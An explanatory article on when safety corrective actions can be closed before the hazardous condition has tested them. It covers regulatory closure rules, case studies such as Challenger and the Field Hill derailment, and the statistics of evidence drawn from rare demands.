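# Closing safety fixes before they have been tested under the hazardous condition

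## What it means to close a corrective action

A corrective action is a change that an organisation makes to stop a known safety problem from happening again. For example, an airline might redesign a part after a crash, a hospital might rewrite a drug protocol after an overdose, or an AI developer might retrain a model that gave someone dangerous advice. Quality managers use the term more strictly than people use the everyday word "fix". The Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of medical device regulators and manufacturers, distinguishes a corrective action from a correction in its *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010). Reworking a faulty batch of syringes is a correction because it deals with the fault already found, while changing the machine that produced the batch is a corrective action because it removes the cause. The newer international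 definition, which device auditors use in MDSAP's *Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure*, explicitly includes preventing recurrence.

Closing a corrective action is the formal decision that it requires no further work. This is usually routine, but it becomes difficult when the problem does harm only in rare circumstances, such as a flood, extreme cold, the failure of other equipment or an unusual input to a computer. Those circumstances are the hazardous condition, and each occasion on which they occur and the fix has to work is a demand. The closing date usually arrives long before the first demand, so organisations regularly close fixes that have never had to work under the hazardous condition. They therefore have to decide what other evidence is enough to justify closure.

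### From finding to closure

Industries use different terms but follow much the same steps. Someone finds a problem through an accident, an inspection or a complaint, and investigators then look for the cause. The Global Harmonization Task Force tells them to expect several causes and not to mistake symptoms for causes, but also to set an end point, since an endless investigation delays the repair. For example, they could reasonably stop once removing the causes found so far would correct 80% of the effects. That rule is fair for a factory with frequent small defects but less reassuring for a rare hazard, because the remaining 20% may include the rare and serious case.

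Next the organisation chooses a change. The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run nuclear sites and laboratories, told managers in its corrective action guide (DOE, 2006) to name a deliverable for each action, such as a revised procedure or a record of completed training, as objective evidence of completion. Before any work began, managers were also to plan how someone independent would review the result. If the permanent fix would take a long time, they were to put in place an interim measure, meaning a temporary restriction or procedure that lowers the risk. The organisation then makes the change.

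Two checks follow a corrective action, and they are easy to confuse. The implementation check confirms that staff carried out the fix as described. The effectiveness check, which industry calls verification of effectiveness, confirms that the fix prevents the problem. A new procedure can pass the implementation check the day the organisation publishes it. It takes longer to find out whether workers understand it, follow it and have fewer accidents as a result.

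Berkeley Lab's *What exactly is an Effectiveness Review (ER)?* (2026) outlines how a laboratory does the slower check. Reviewers read the original analysis of the cause, watch people work, interview them and look for measurable improvement, such as a downward trend in adverse events. They then judge the fix effective, partially effective or ineffective. If it is anything less than effective, the laboratory must develop new or revised actions. DOE added that reviewers should judge the whole set of actions against the original problem, because the problem can remain even when each action works.

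Organisations often close a corrective action after verifying that it was implemented but before checking whether it worked, so "closed" on a form may mean only that somebody did the work. DOE's *Quality Assurance Program Guide* (2011) lists verifying implementation, then documenting closure, then determining effectiveness, and it reserves the last step for significant problems. Berkeley Lab reviews effectiveness mainly for high-risk issues, and typically completes the review six to twelve months after closing the issue. DOE's current order, *Quality Assurance* (2026), requires organisations to identify causes and to include the prevention of recurrence in their planning, but its criterion on quality improvement doesn't mention a separate effectiveness check.

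In its 2006 guide, DOE called missing follow-up one of the most significant and most frequently cited weaknesses in its own system for learning from problems. It pointed to two famous cases elsewhere, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. By DOE's account, people in both cases had already reported the problems and put corrective actions in place, but nobody had verified that the actions were complete and had worked.

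### Why the two checks come apart

In a hypothetical example, a drainage pump that protects a low-lying site has failed in 30% of floods, which come once in ten years on average. A crew repairs the pump during a dry summer. Engineers inspect the work and estimate an 80% chance that it fixed the fault. If it didn't, the pump will still fail in 30% of floods.

An inspector can do the implementation check that same afternoon, confirming that the new part is in, the wiring matches the drawing, and the motor turns. But he can't see how the repaired pump behaves in a flood until one comes, which may take ten years. Even then, a single flood would provide little evidence of whether the repair worked, since the unrepaired pump got through seven floods in ten.

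If the pump had to work every week, the effectiveness check could follow the implementation check within a month or two. In *Best Practice for Effectiveness Review*, a guide for DOE's contractors, Kontes and Pawlaczyk (2022) advise setting the review date by how often the conditions behind the problem recur. For a monthly activity, they recommend watching the first few months and holding the review in the following quarter. Where the conditions are random or uncertain, they suggest a review six to twelve months after the last action, but they also insist that the fix needs enough time to be "challenged". These two pieces of advice conflict for the pump, because a review after twelve months will very probably find that there has been no flood.

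Under the rule in the University of Miami's *Follow-up Reviews and Effectiveness Checks*, a manager waits for some time and then verifies that the problem has not recurred. If it hasn't, the plan counts as successful. That is reasonable for faults that would show up again quickly. In a run of dry years, though, the pump would pass whether the repair was good, bad or never made.

Kontes and Pawlaczyk mostly recognize this trap. They write that lack of recurrence alone cannot decide effectiveness, and that reviewers should look for the absence of the conditions that caused the original event. The first ground they list for calling a fix effective is that the problem had an identified opportunity to recur and did not. Such an opportunity is the same thing as a demand. But the same list later includes "no recurrence of similar issues" without that requirement, which undermines the point. They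 also accept too little running time as a ground for an "ineffective" verdict and advise another review several months later, though for the pump those months are likely to be just as dry.

DOE's 2006 guide addressed the problem more directly. Under it, reviewers ask whether the same or similar circumstances have arisen since the fix, and whether enough time has passed for them to arise. If a fix matters only under specific conditions that have not yet occurred, the reviewers should find out whether they can simulate them. If they can't, they may describe the conditions in their report and recommend a later review, when the conditions will occur. In the guide's example, a review is due in six months but the relevant emergency exercise is eight months away, so the manager may decide to extend the deadline. This advice is sensible, but it is harder to follow when the condition is a flood, which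 can't be scheduled. For the pump, it would mean keeping the file open for something like a decade, and few organisations seem likely to do that.

*Recommendations*, a chapter from a handbook on incident reporting, explains that adverse events are so infrequent that investigators often cannot tell whether a recommendation has made a system any safer, and must measure its effect indirectly. A simulator study, for example, can show the short-term benefit of training operators to keep track of their situation. The chapter also warns that people can use indirect measures to defend a favoured recommendation even when more direct evidence casts doubt on it.

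### What closure changes

Closure matters because other decisions depend on it. The clearest case is a restriction that stays in force while a problem is open. A space shuttle rule discussed at the hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made every open problem in certain criticality classes a constraint on launch until it was "resolved". Engineers could resolve a problem by establishing a control against recurrence and determining that it was effectively in place, or by supplying "sufficient rationale" for concluding that the problem would not occur on that flight. Under the second option, a good enough argument could lift the restriction without any repair. How far such an argument can be trusted depends on the people who judge it. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and its contractor at first did not see that the booster joint was faulty,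 later left the fault unrepaired, and in the end accepted the danger and kept flying.

Closing an action also redirects money and attention. At the invented site, the owner returns the hired standby pump, drops the rule against storing equipment in the basement, and gives the maintenance crew another job. These interim measures protected the site whether or not the repair worked, so if the repair is bad, closing the action leaves the site more exposed than before.

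Manufacturers also count closures in their statistics. The Global Harmonization Task Force warns them that the number of actions opened and closed is not enough to judge whether the process works. The count is still tempting to use because it is available immediately and rises with each closure.

Closing a corrective action also changes the public record. *Comet Flights Resume*, a short newspaper report from London on 23 March 1954, announced that Britain's Comet jetliners were carrying passengers again, ten weeks after one had crashed into the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The first aircraft left for Johannesburg with 36 passengers, and anyone reading the paper that day would have thought the matter was settled.

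### Three ways a closed fix fails

A closed fix can fail because it addressed the wrong cause, as happened with the Comet. After the crash in January 1954, the fleet stopped flying while the manufacturer, de Havilland, made modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", as quoted in the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists control-surface flutter among the suspected causes. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954*, mechanics modified that aircraft's airframe, controls and engine fire protection. In February the fuselage also went through a proving test at 11 pounds per square inch. G-ALYY crashed sixteen days after passenger flights resumed.

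Investigators later traced the January crash to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin. Nobody had skimped on the work, and an implementation check would have found every modification in place. The pressure test did not guard against this cause either, because one test shows that a cabin is strong enough on the day, whereas fatigue builds up over many flights.

A fix can also fail because nobody carried it out properly. DOE gives the example of a revised procedure that an organisation publishes but its workers never take in. *Recommendations* describes a case in which the US Army, after earlier incidents, sent out messages telling soldiers not to use unvented heaters in living spaces because the exhaust contains carbon monoxide. Many soldiers went on using them in poorly ventilated tents, and several died. An official who checked only that the messages had gone out would have found nothing wrong.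 This kind of failure is the easiest to catch in advance, provided that the person checking observes what people do, which in this case meant inspecting the tents.

A fix can also be right but too weak for the real condition. At Udairi Range in Kuwait, pilots had trouble telling observation posts from targets, and there had been four incidents in eight months. The range staff changed the target, built a tower to mark an observation post, and painted its roof white with a red cross. A "friendly fire" accident followed anyway. US Central Command's investigators found that posts and targets "remain hard for pilots to see day or night". The changes were improvements, since a painted roof is easier to see than an unpainted one, but they were not enough for a pilot in the middle of an attack. *Recommendations* judges the case more harshly, as a series of piecemeal remedies that never reached the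 underlying problem. On that reading, the fixes were misdirected, as with the Comet, so a weak fix can't always be clearly separated from a misdirected one.

A weak fix can pass a mild test. The repaired pump may empty a test tank but then clog with silt in a real flood, or overheat on its second night. The same chapter notes that incidents seldom recur in the same form, so a fix needs some margin for variations nobody has seen yet.

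The engineers have already checked the workmanship, so most of their remaining 20% doubt about the pump must be about whether the diagnosis was right and whether the repair is strong enough. Inspecting the pump again in dry weather will not reduce that doubt by much.

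## What regulators require before they close a fix

Whether "closed" means that a fix works depends on the closure rule. In the United States, most regulators and accident investigators close a file once the responsible organisation has done what it agreed to do. The rules for medical devices also require the manufacturer to have evidence that the change was effective. None of the rules in the table below requires a fix to have worked under the hazardous condition before closure.

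Two of the bodies in the table investigate accidents and can only recommend changes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers transport, and its *Safety Recommendations Database* defines every status a recommendation can have. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) covers chemical accidents. The other bodies enforce binding rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one rule for packages that carry radioactive material, *§ 71.133 Corrective action*, and a nearly identical one for stored spent fuel, *§ 72.172 Corrective action*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its amended quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking. State agencies oversee rail transit under federal regulations, and the latest amendments appear in the Federal Transit Administration's *49 CFR Part 674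 Changes* (2024). The road safety regulator, NHTSA, enforces 49 CFR Part 573, which covers vehicle recalls.

| Field | Who decides | Evidence needed | Does closure require evidence of effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport accident recommendations (NTSB) | Board members, after staff evaluate the recipient's reply | The recipient has completed the recommended action, or an alternative that meets its objective | No |
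| Chemical accident recommendations (CSB) | Board members, by a vote on the staff's evaluation | The same | No |
| Nuclear packages and spent fuel storage (NRC) | The licensee or certificate holder, which must report to its own management | For significant problems, a known cause and action "to preclude repetition" | Arguably, but the rule sets no method |
| Medical devices, until February 2026 (FDA) | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Verification or validation that the action is effective and does not harm the device | Yes, though a test can supply it |
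| Medical devices, since February 2026 (rule based on ISO 13485) | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | A check for harm to safety and performance, and a review of effectiveness | Yes, through the review |
| Rail transit corrective action plans (Federal Transit Administration) | The state oversight agency, under its own written procedure | The transit agency has carried out the approved plan | No, though the state must separately review whether longer-term safety measures work |
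| Vehicle recalls (49 CFR Part 573) | The manufacturer designs the remedy, and NHTSA can challenge it | Reports on how many vehicles dealers have repaired | No |

### How the rules work in practice

A recommendation can be closed even if nobody followed it, so the word "closed" alone doesn't show whether it was adopted. The NTSB also closes a file when the recipient disagrees and more letters would not change its mind, or when the recipient never replied. The CSB closes a file as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received" if the recipient has refused or has sent nothing for 270 days, and the board concludes that further persuasion is pointless.

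Under the NTSB's definitions, a recipient need not act on a recommendation if it convinces the board that the proposed action would not be effective. The board then closes the recommendation as "Reconsidered". The definitions include no status for a completed action that later turns out not to work.

The nuclear wording is more demanding and harder to apply. For a significant problem, the licensee must determine the cause and take corrective action "to preclude repetition". The rule for power reactors, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, uses almost the same phrase. If the phrase describes the purpose of the action, a licensee complies by choosing a change aimed at the cause. But nobody can show compliance on the day of closure if it describes a result, because the problem could recur at any time afterwards. This stricter reading matters mostly after a second failure from the same cause, which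 suggests that the first response was inadequate.

Device manufacturers have to produce evidence that a fix works before they close it. Under the former 21 CFR 820.100, which FDA slides quote, they had to verify or validate a corrective action to ensure that it was effective and did not adversely affect the finished device. Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter*, a vendor's copy of a letter from the agency, describes a manufacturer that had approved design changes but had neither performed nor documented any work to evaluate whether the corrective action was effective. That was a violation by itself, so inspectors did not have to wait for the changed design to fail.

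The current rule incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. It requires a manufacturer to review whether a corrective action was effective and to verify that it has not harmed the device's safety or performance. "Review" sounds looser than "verify or validate", though it's too early to say whether inspectors will accept less. Both versions let the manufacturer choose the method. The company in the warning letter kept a database of automated external defibrillators, which may hang on a wall for years before anyone needs one. For such devices, the evidence available at closure that a fix works will nearly always come from bench tests.

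Rail transit keeps the two kinds of check in separate files. The Federal Transit Administration's *Safety Risk Mitigations and Corrective Actions Guide* (2019) uses "corrective action" more narrowly than other industries do. A safety risk mitigation controls a hazard and lasts as long as the hazard does, while a corrective action restores compliance and closes after implementation. In the guide's example, the mitigation is a formal inspection programme. If the programme has too few inspectors, the transit agency addresses the shortage with a corrective action, which it can complete.

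The binding rules also separate carrying out a fix from checking whether it works. Except in an emergency, a state agency must approve a corrective action plan before the transit agency carries it out. *Corrective action plans*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still included that requirement in February 2026. The plan must specify the actions, the schedule and the people responsible, and the state may send inspectors unannounced to check progress. The 2024 amendments also changed what a plan must address from "risks and hazards" to a "deficiency", which is easier to declare finished. Information about whether mitigations are effective reaches the state separately.

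States set the details of closure. The *Oregon Administrative Rules* require the transit agency to submit verification that it has implemented the actions. The state agency must verify this and approve closure before the transit agency may treat the matter as closed. In workshop slides, the Federal Transit Administration (2020) labelled a plan's final stage "Close and Monitor". Monitoring is therefore expected, but it is no longer a condition of closing the plan.

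Vehicle recalls give the manufacturer the most control over the remedy. It designs the repair, describes it to NHTSA and then reports how many vehicles have received it. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the repair before dealers start work. A manufacturer could therefore report that nearly every affected car has been repaired, even if the new part doesn't solve the problem. NHTSA can later judge the remedy inadequate, sometimes after opening a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall worked.

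### The case for closing on completion

Accident investigators have good reason to close a recommendation once the recipient has done what it asked. An NTSB recommendation usually identifies a problem and specifies how to correct it. That makes it close to an instruction, so it seems fair to judge recipients on whether they followed it. If a railway installs exactly the alarm the board asked for and the alarm turns out to be useless, the mistake was the board's, and keeping the railway's file open would blame the wrong party.

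Recipients also need an end point, because CSB recommendations are voluntary and a company has less reason to start work on one it can never close. Closure helps investigators too. The NTSB has issued more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967. If each stayed open until the next similar emergency, its staff would have trouble telling recipients who had done nothing from those who had finished the work and were waiting for it to be tested.

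The wait could also be very long. Floods reach the invented pump site once in ten years on average, so there is about a one-in-three chance of no flood in the first ten years after the repair. By then the engineers who understood the repair may have retired. For an accident that happens once in fifty years, a rule requiring a real demand before closure would in effect forbid closure.

Chris Johnson points out in *Recommendations* that the same rarity often leaves investigators with only indirect measures of whether a remedy works. He suggests repeating these measurements, partly because support for a remedy can fade as people forget the incident that prompted it. He also warns that a remedy can change behaviour in ways that take many months to appear. For example, cyclists who have to wear helmets may ride faster, and drivers with advanced brakes may brake later. Other researchers reject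 these effects or think they are small, and Johnson takes that disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to rule out side effects.

His point weakens the argument from rarity. A regulator can't reasonably wait fifty years for direct evidence, but it can ask for indirect evidence before it closes the file, and the device rules show that an industry can tolerate such a requirement. The fairness argument still holds, since it would be odd to hold a railway responsible for an alarm it did not choose. One answer is to end the recipient's obligation when the work is complete and make someone else responsible for finding out whether it helped. The transit rules come fairly close to this, if the state agency acts on the information it collects.

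Indirect evidence can still be used wishfully, as Johnson warned. In the winter before the Challenger accident, a contractor gave 17 reasons for closing a file.

### The O-ring entry before Challenger's last flight

Each of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments with a nozzle at the bottom. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. On several flights, gas had reached the rings and eroded them. On 25 June 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the rocket motors, opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had also eroded, but it had held. The engineers' model, which assumed that the first ring would seal, allowed for at most 0.090 inches of erosion.

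Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint under the shuttle rule for open problems, but then waived it flight by flight. Meanwhile, Marshall and Thiokol adopted a corrective action for the nozzle joints, which was to check them for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100. At the lower pressure, the putty in front of the rings could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

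The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explained that air from the stronger check blew holes in the putty, and those holes could direct jets of hot gas onto the rings. Nozzle O-ring problems rose from 12% of flights to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% at 200. Engineers on both sides knew that the check could contribute to erosion, but they kept the higher pressure to be sure that the joint passed its leak test.

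Thiokol began closing the problem on 6 December 1985, when Brian Russell, one of its engineers, wrote to Al McDonald, who directed the motor project, with 17 reasons for closure. They included test results, plans for future tests and a company task force's work so far. McDonald sent the request to NASA on 10 December. He listed all the O-ring erosion problems, including the one under the launch constraint, and acknowledged that a full resolution would take some time. On 18 December staff at Marshall recorded "contractor closure received" in the problem-tracking system. On 23 January 1986 they added that the "problem is considered closed".

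Challenger launched five days later, with its booster joints at 31°F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had damaged rings in both boosters.

Russell told the commission that engineers normally closed a problem after implementing and verifying a corrective action. The O-ring problems were far from that stage, since the task force was still working on ways to keep hot gas off the rings and hoped to put a new design into a test motor in January. When the chairman asked why Thiokol would close the problem at that point, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." As he understood it, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more.

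The main fault was therefore ignoring the closure rule. Some of the 17 reasons were promises of future work, which might justify patience but can't count as verification. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear agreed that the problem should have stayed open. They testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request, and that the staff who ran the tracking system had entered the closure by mistake while the letter was still under review.

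If their account is right, the procedure was also too weak, because staff could close a critical problem based on a contractor's letter, without a signature from the manager who had imposed the constraint. The commission also criticized NASA's rules for reporting problems, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), because they were spread over numerous documents and people disagreed about which one applied.

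The mistaken entry probably didn't decide the launch. Mulloy and Wear said that the constraint was still in force and that they had waived it for Challenger, as they had for the earlier flights. The constraint also concerned the nozzle joint, while the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two segments. But because of the entry, the quality representative who normally alerted managers to open problems at the readiness reviews had no open O-ring problem to raise. Challenger flew without any record of a waiver or even of an explicit constraint.

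A proper effectiveness check would have had to consider cold weather. When the Presidential Commission compared every flight, it found heat damage to O-rings on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. Before the launch, managers had looked only at the flights with damage, and without the undamaged flights they could not see that the damage was concentrated in the cold. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, told the Commission that inadequate trend analysis was one of the failures behind the launch decision.

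### The hazard reports from Field Hill

Trend analysis was also inadequate before a railway accident 33 years later, again in extreme cold. On 4 February 2019, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed on Field Hill, near Field, British Columbia, where the track descends steeply for 13.5 miles through several sharp curves. All three crew members died. In January and February of earlier years, other crews had filed hazard reports about grain trains that braked poorly on the hill. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R22-03* (2022), the company closed these reports year after year without assessing the risk or taking sufficient corrective action.

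The investigators also looked at how the company handled hazard reports generally. Some closed reports did not make clear what anyone had done in response. They also did not show that anyone had verified that the action was complete (an implementation check) or that it had worked (an effectiveness check).

At Field Hill, unlike the flood-prone site, severe cold came back every winter, and each new batch of reports was direct evidence that the earlier responses had not solved the problem. Keeping a single report open until the following February would probably have shown this. Instead, the crews grew used to the condition and expected to need nearly all the available braking on the way down.

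Canadian Pacific's wheel temperature detectors were a second source of evidence. Braking heats a wheel, so a cold wheel on a descending train suggests a weak brake. The company collected the readings but was not actively analysing them at the time, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada called a missed opportunity to identify the hazard. In the years before the accident, the company had also changed its operating procedures for the hill, including the speed threshold for descending trains, without analysing how the changes would affect safety.

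As with the O-rings, people mostly ignored an existing rule. Canadian Pacific's own procedure set out steps for escalating a safety issue until it was resolved, but staff did not always follow them. Canadian regulations, however, leave a gap. They require a railway to carry out a risk assessment when it identifies a "safety concern", but don't define the term. The company did not regard the trend in the reports as a safety concern, so it did not carry out an assessment. Yet its own definition covered conditions that could threaten safe operations and present a direct risk to employees, and weak brakes on a mountain grade would seem an obvious example.

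The regulator, Transport Canada, oversaw the company's health and safety committee in Calgary, but it too missed the lack of corrective action on the braking reports.

In response, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that the government require Canadian Pacific to demonstrate that its safety system could identify hazards from employee reports and data trends, assess the risks, and "validate" that its mitigation measures were effective. This recommendation would be hard to close on completed paperwork alone, because completing the recommended action largely means showing that it works. Investigators can ask for such a demonstration in a recommendation without changing their general closure rule.

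By December 2023 Transport Canada had completed two targeted audits and told Canadian Pacific to amend its process for identifying safety concerns. The company argued that the recommendation should be closed. It disputes that its system had deficiencies calling for more oversight, and says Transport Canada's audits confirmed that the system was effective. In February 2024 the board rated the government's response "Satisfactory Intent" and kept the file active because Transport Canada was still assessing the amended process.

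## How much a quiet period proves

On Field Hill, the cold returned every winter, so each earlier response was tested. Most fixes for rare hazards are not tested regularly, so their owners rely on a quiet period, a time in which the problem has not returned. How much that proves depends on how likely the quiet would have been if the fix had not worked. A short calculation answers this for the pump at the flood-prone site.

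### One quiet year at the pump

The engineers started out 80% sure that the repair had worked. This calculation assumes that the pump never fails if the repair worked, and that floods arrive at random, once every ten years on average. If the repair didn't work, the pump fails in 30% of floods, or about 0.03 times a year. Its chance of getting through a year without failing is then e^(-0.03), or about 97%.

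A quiet year can happen in two ways. There is an 80% chance that the pump is fixed, in which case a quiet year is certain. There is a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case a quiet year is still 97% likely, which adds 19.4% for a total of 99.4%. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the pump is fixed after a quiet year is 80 divided by 99.4, or about 80.5%. A year of waiting has therefore raised the engineers' confidence by about half a percentage point.

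Even that small gain comes only from the chance that a flood happened and nobody recorded it. If the owner knows there was no flood, confidence stays at 80%, however many years pass.

| Evidence since the repair | Chance of seeing it with an uncured pump | Confidence that the pump is cured |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, known to be without a flood | 100% | 80% |
| One year without a failure, floods not recorded | 97% | 80.5% |
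| Ten years without a failure, floods not recorded | 74% | 84% |
| One flood survived | 70% | 85% |
| Five floods survived | 17% | 96% |
| Ten floods survived | 3% | 99% |

To become 95% sure, the engineers need five floods, which would take about fifty years.

The assumption that a cured pump never fails is strong, since any pump can break for an unrelated reason. The assumption makes little difference while the pump keeps working. If cured pumps fail in 2% of floods, ten clean floods still give a 99% chance that the repair worked. But the assumption matters a great deal after a failure. If cured pumps never fail, one failure proves that the repair didn't work, but if they fail in 2% of floods, a failure in the first flood leaves a 21% chance that it did.

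### The rule of three

The 80% was the engineers' own estimate, and an inspector may not want to rely on it. He can instead ask how unreliable the pump could still be, given the floods it has survived.

Suppose the pump fails in each flood with unknown probability p, independently of what happened in other floods. It survives n floods in a row with probability (1 - p)^n, so a long run of successes is unlikely if p is high. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 - p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 1 - 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3.

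| Demands without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Rule of three (3/n) | Average wait at the pump site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No use | 10 years |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 30 years |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 100 years |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 590 years |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 2,990 years |

After ten floods without a failure, the inspector can say only that the pump probably fails in fewer than 26% of floods, a limit barely below its 30% failure rate before the repair. The engineers, however, were 99% sure after the same ten floods that the repair had fixed the pump.

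The two results differ because the engineers considered only a perfect pump and the old one, while the inspector also allowed for a partial repair. If the repair cut the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the pump would still get through ten floods about 35% of the time. The 99% therefore means that the pump is almost certainly better than it used to be. Unless the engineers have separate grounds for ruling out a partial repair, they still know little about whether the repair was sufficient.

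### Counting demands

Both calculations use floods as the evidence, and time matters only because floods take time to occur. Likewise, if a carmaker fixes brakes that fail on ice, a million miles driven in summer add nothing to n. A review six to twelve months after closure, the usual interval at Berkeley Lab, should therefore record how many demands occurred in that time, even if there were none.

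A company with a hundred similar pumps at a hundred similar sites would collect demands faster, with about ten floods a year. But if one storm causes all ten, the pumps have faced the same water and silt, and the company has learned less than it would from ten separate storms. The formula assumes that demands are independent. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call this assumption an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, whose demands come far apart.

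The demands also have to resemble the ones the fix is meant to handle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so an operating system that runs well at one site may do badly at another. By the same reasoning, ten shallow floods count as ten demands in the formula but prove little about how the fix will perform in a deep one.

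### Other reasons for quiet

Organisations usually repair things after a bad run, and bad runs tend to end whether or not anyone acts, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a water company owns 1,000 identical pumps, each of which fails once a year on average, purely by chance. In any one year, about 80 of them will fail three times or more. The company sends crews to repair those 80, which averaged 3.3 failures each, but the repairs have no effect. The following year the same pumps average one failure each, and more than a third have none, so the repairs appear to have cut failures by 70%.

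The effect is even stronger after a single rare accident, since the following year will nearly always look better than the year of the accident. The company can guard against this by leaving the bad run out of its baseline or by comparing the repaired pumps with similar unrepaired ones.

The 30% failure rate at the flood-prone site may be inflated for the same reason, since the owner called the crew after seeing the pump fail. If the true rate was 15%, surviving one flood would raise the engineers' confidence from 80% to only 82.5%.

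Missed reports weaken the evidence in the same way. If staff report only half of the failures, an uncured pump will seem to survive 85% of floods instead of 70%, and one clean report again gives 82.5%. Ten clean reports give about 95%, not 99%. Closing the file could make reporting worse, since people who think a problem is solved may blame the next failure on something else. Crews who have grown used to a fault, as they did on Field Hill, may not think it worth reporting. An automatic log of every start and stall is better evidence than an absence of complaints.

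### Very low failure rates

The quiet period needed as evidence is much longer when one failure could kill hundreds of people. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, and ask whether anyone could show that software met it.

If a program fails at random at a constant unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, then after any period without failure there is an even chance that the program will run for at least as long again before its first failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of at least a thousand more. To have the same chance of a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already watched the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

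A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that this hasn't happened is to run the repaired program for a long time and see no failure arise from the fix. Evidence from before the fix can contribute, but only alongside that run.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long the tests would take. They considered a program required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

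Butler and Finelli then tried giving credit for fixes by using a reliability growth model, which predicts how well the latest version will work from the failures seen before each repair. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended that trend and found that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued perfectly.

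Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for rare hazards. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so the chance of failure on each one has to be extremely small. A system that receives one input a month can meet the same overall target with a far higher chance of failure per input. If testers could run each of its inputs in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider that optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and someone has to check every answer.

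The pump is this kind of system. Suppose its owner will accept one failure in a thousand years. If a flood comes every ten years, the acceptable failure rate is 1% of floods, and 299 floods without a failure would be enough to show that the pump doesn't fail more often than that. That many floods would take 2,990 years to occur naturally, but it may be possible to stage them in a tank, if the tank is a good enough substitute for a real flood.

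### Testing again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright worked on a real case of this kind, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was at most one failure in a thousand demands, and the utility had a simulator that could produce realistic demands. To be 99% confident that the software met the target, the utility needed 4,603 demands without a failure (the same formula as before, with 0.01 in place of 0.05). The utility had volunteered this test, and the licensing decision did not depend on it.

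If the software fails partway through the test, the utility has to find and remove the fault, then test the program again. Repeating the same test as if the repaired program were new ignores the earlier failure. Starting over seems cautious because the program gets no credit for its earlier successes, but an owner who kept repeating the test would eventually pass by luck, even without fixing anything.

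In their alternative, the utility keeps one running count across all versions. If it initially assumes that every failure probability is equally likely, it needs 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 in total with one failure, or 8,402 with two. A program that fails on its first demand must therefore pass another 6,634 after the repair. One that first fails on the 4,602nd needs only 2,033 more, because the 4,601 demands it passed before the failure still count.

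Littlewood and Wright were not satisfied with this rule, because being 99% sure that the failure probability is below one in a thousand leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. They preferred a target stated as a prediction, for example a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. The first test stays the same length, but one failure raises the total number of demands to 9,229. Even if the program fails on the last demand of the first test, it has to pass 4,627 more, so the test after a failure is always longer than the original.

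Both rules assume that the fix leaves the failure probability unchanged, because nobody knows how much the removed fault mattered. This assumption is less harsh than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one of those faults would make no visible difference.

The assumption also leaves out the possibility that the fix made things worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model is not conservative enough for this reason, and say that a better one would be hard to build. This gap is serious because a bad fix is one of the main things a check before closure should catch.

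### Evidence from before the fix

Later work approached the gap with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then work from the least favourable starting assumptions consistent with those beliefs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a new program that replaces an old one.

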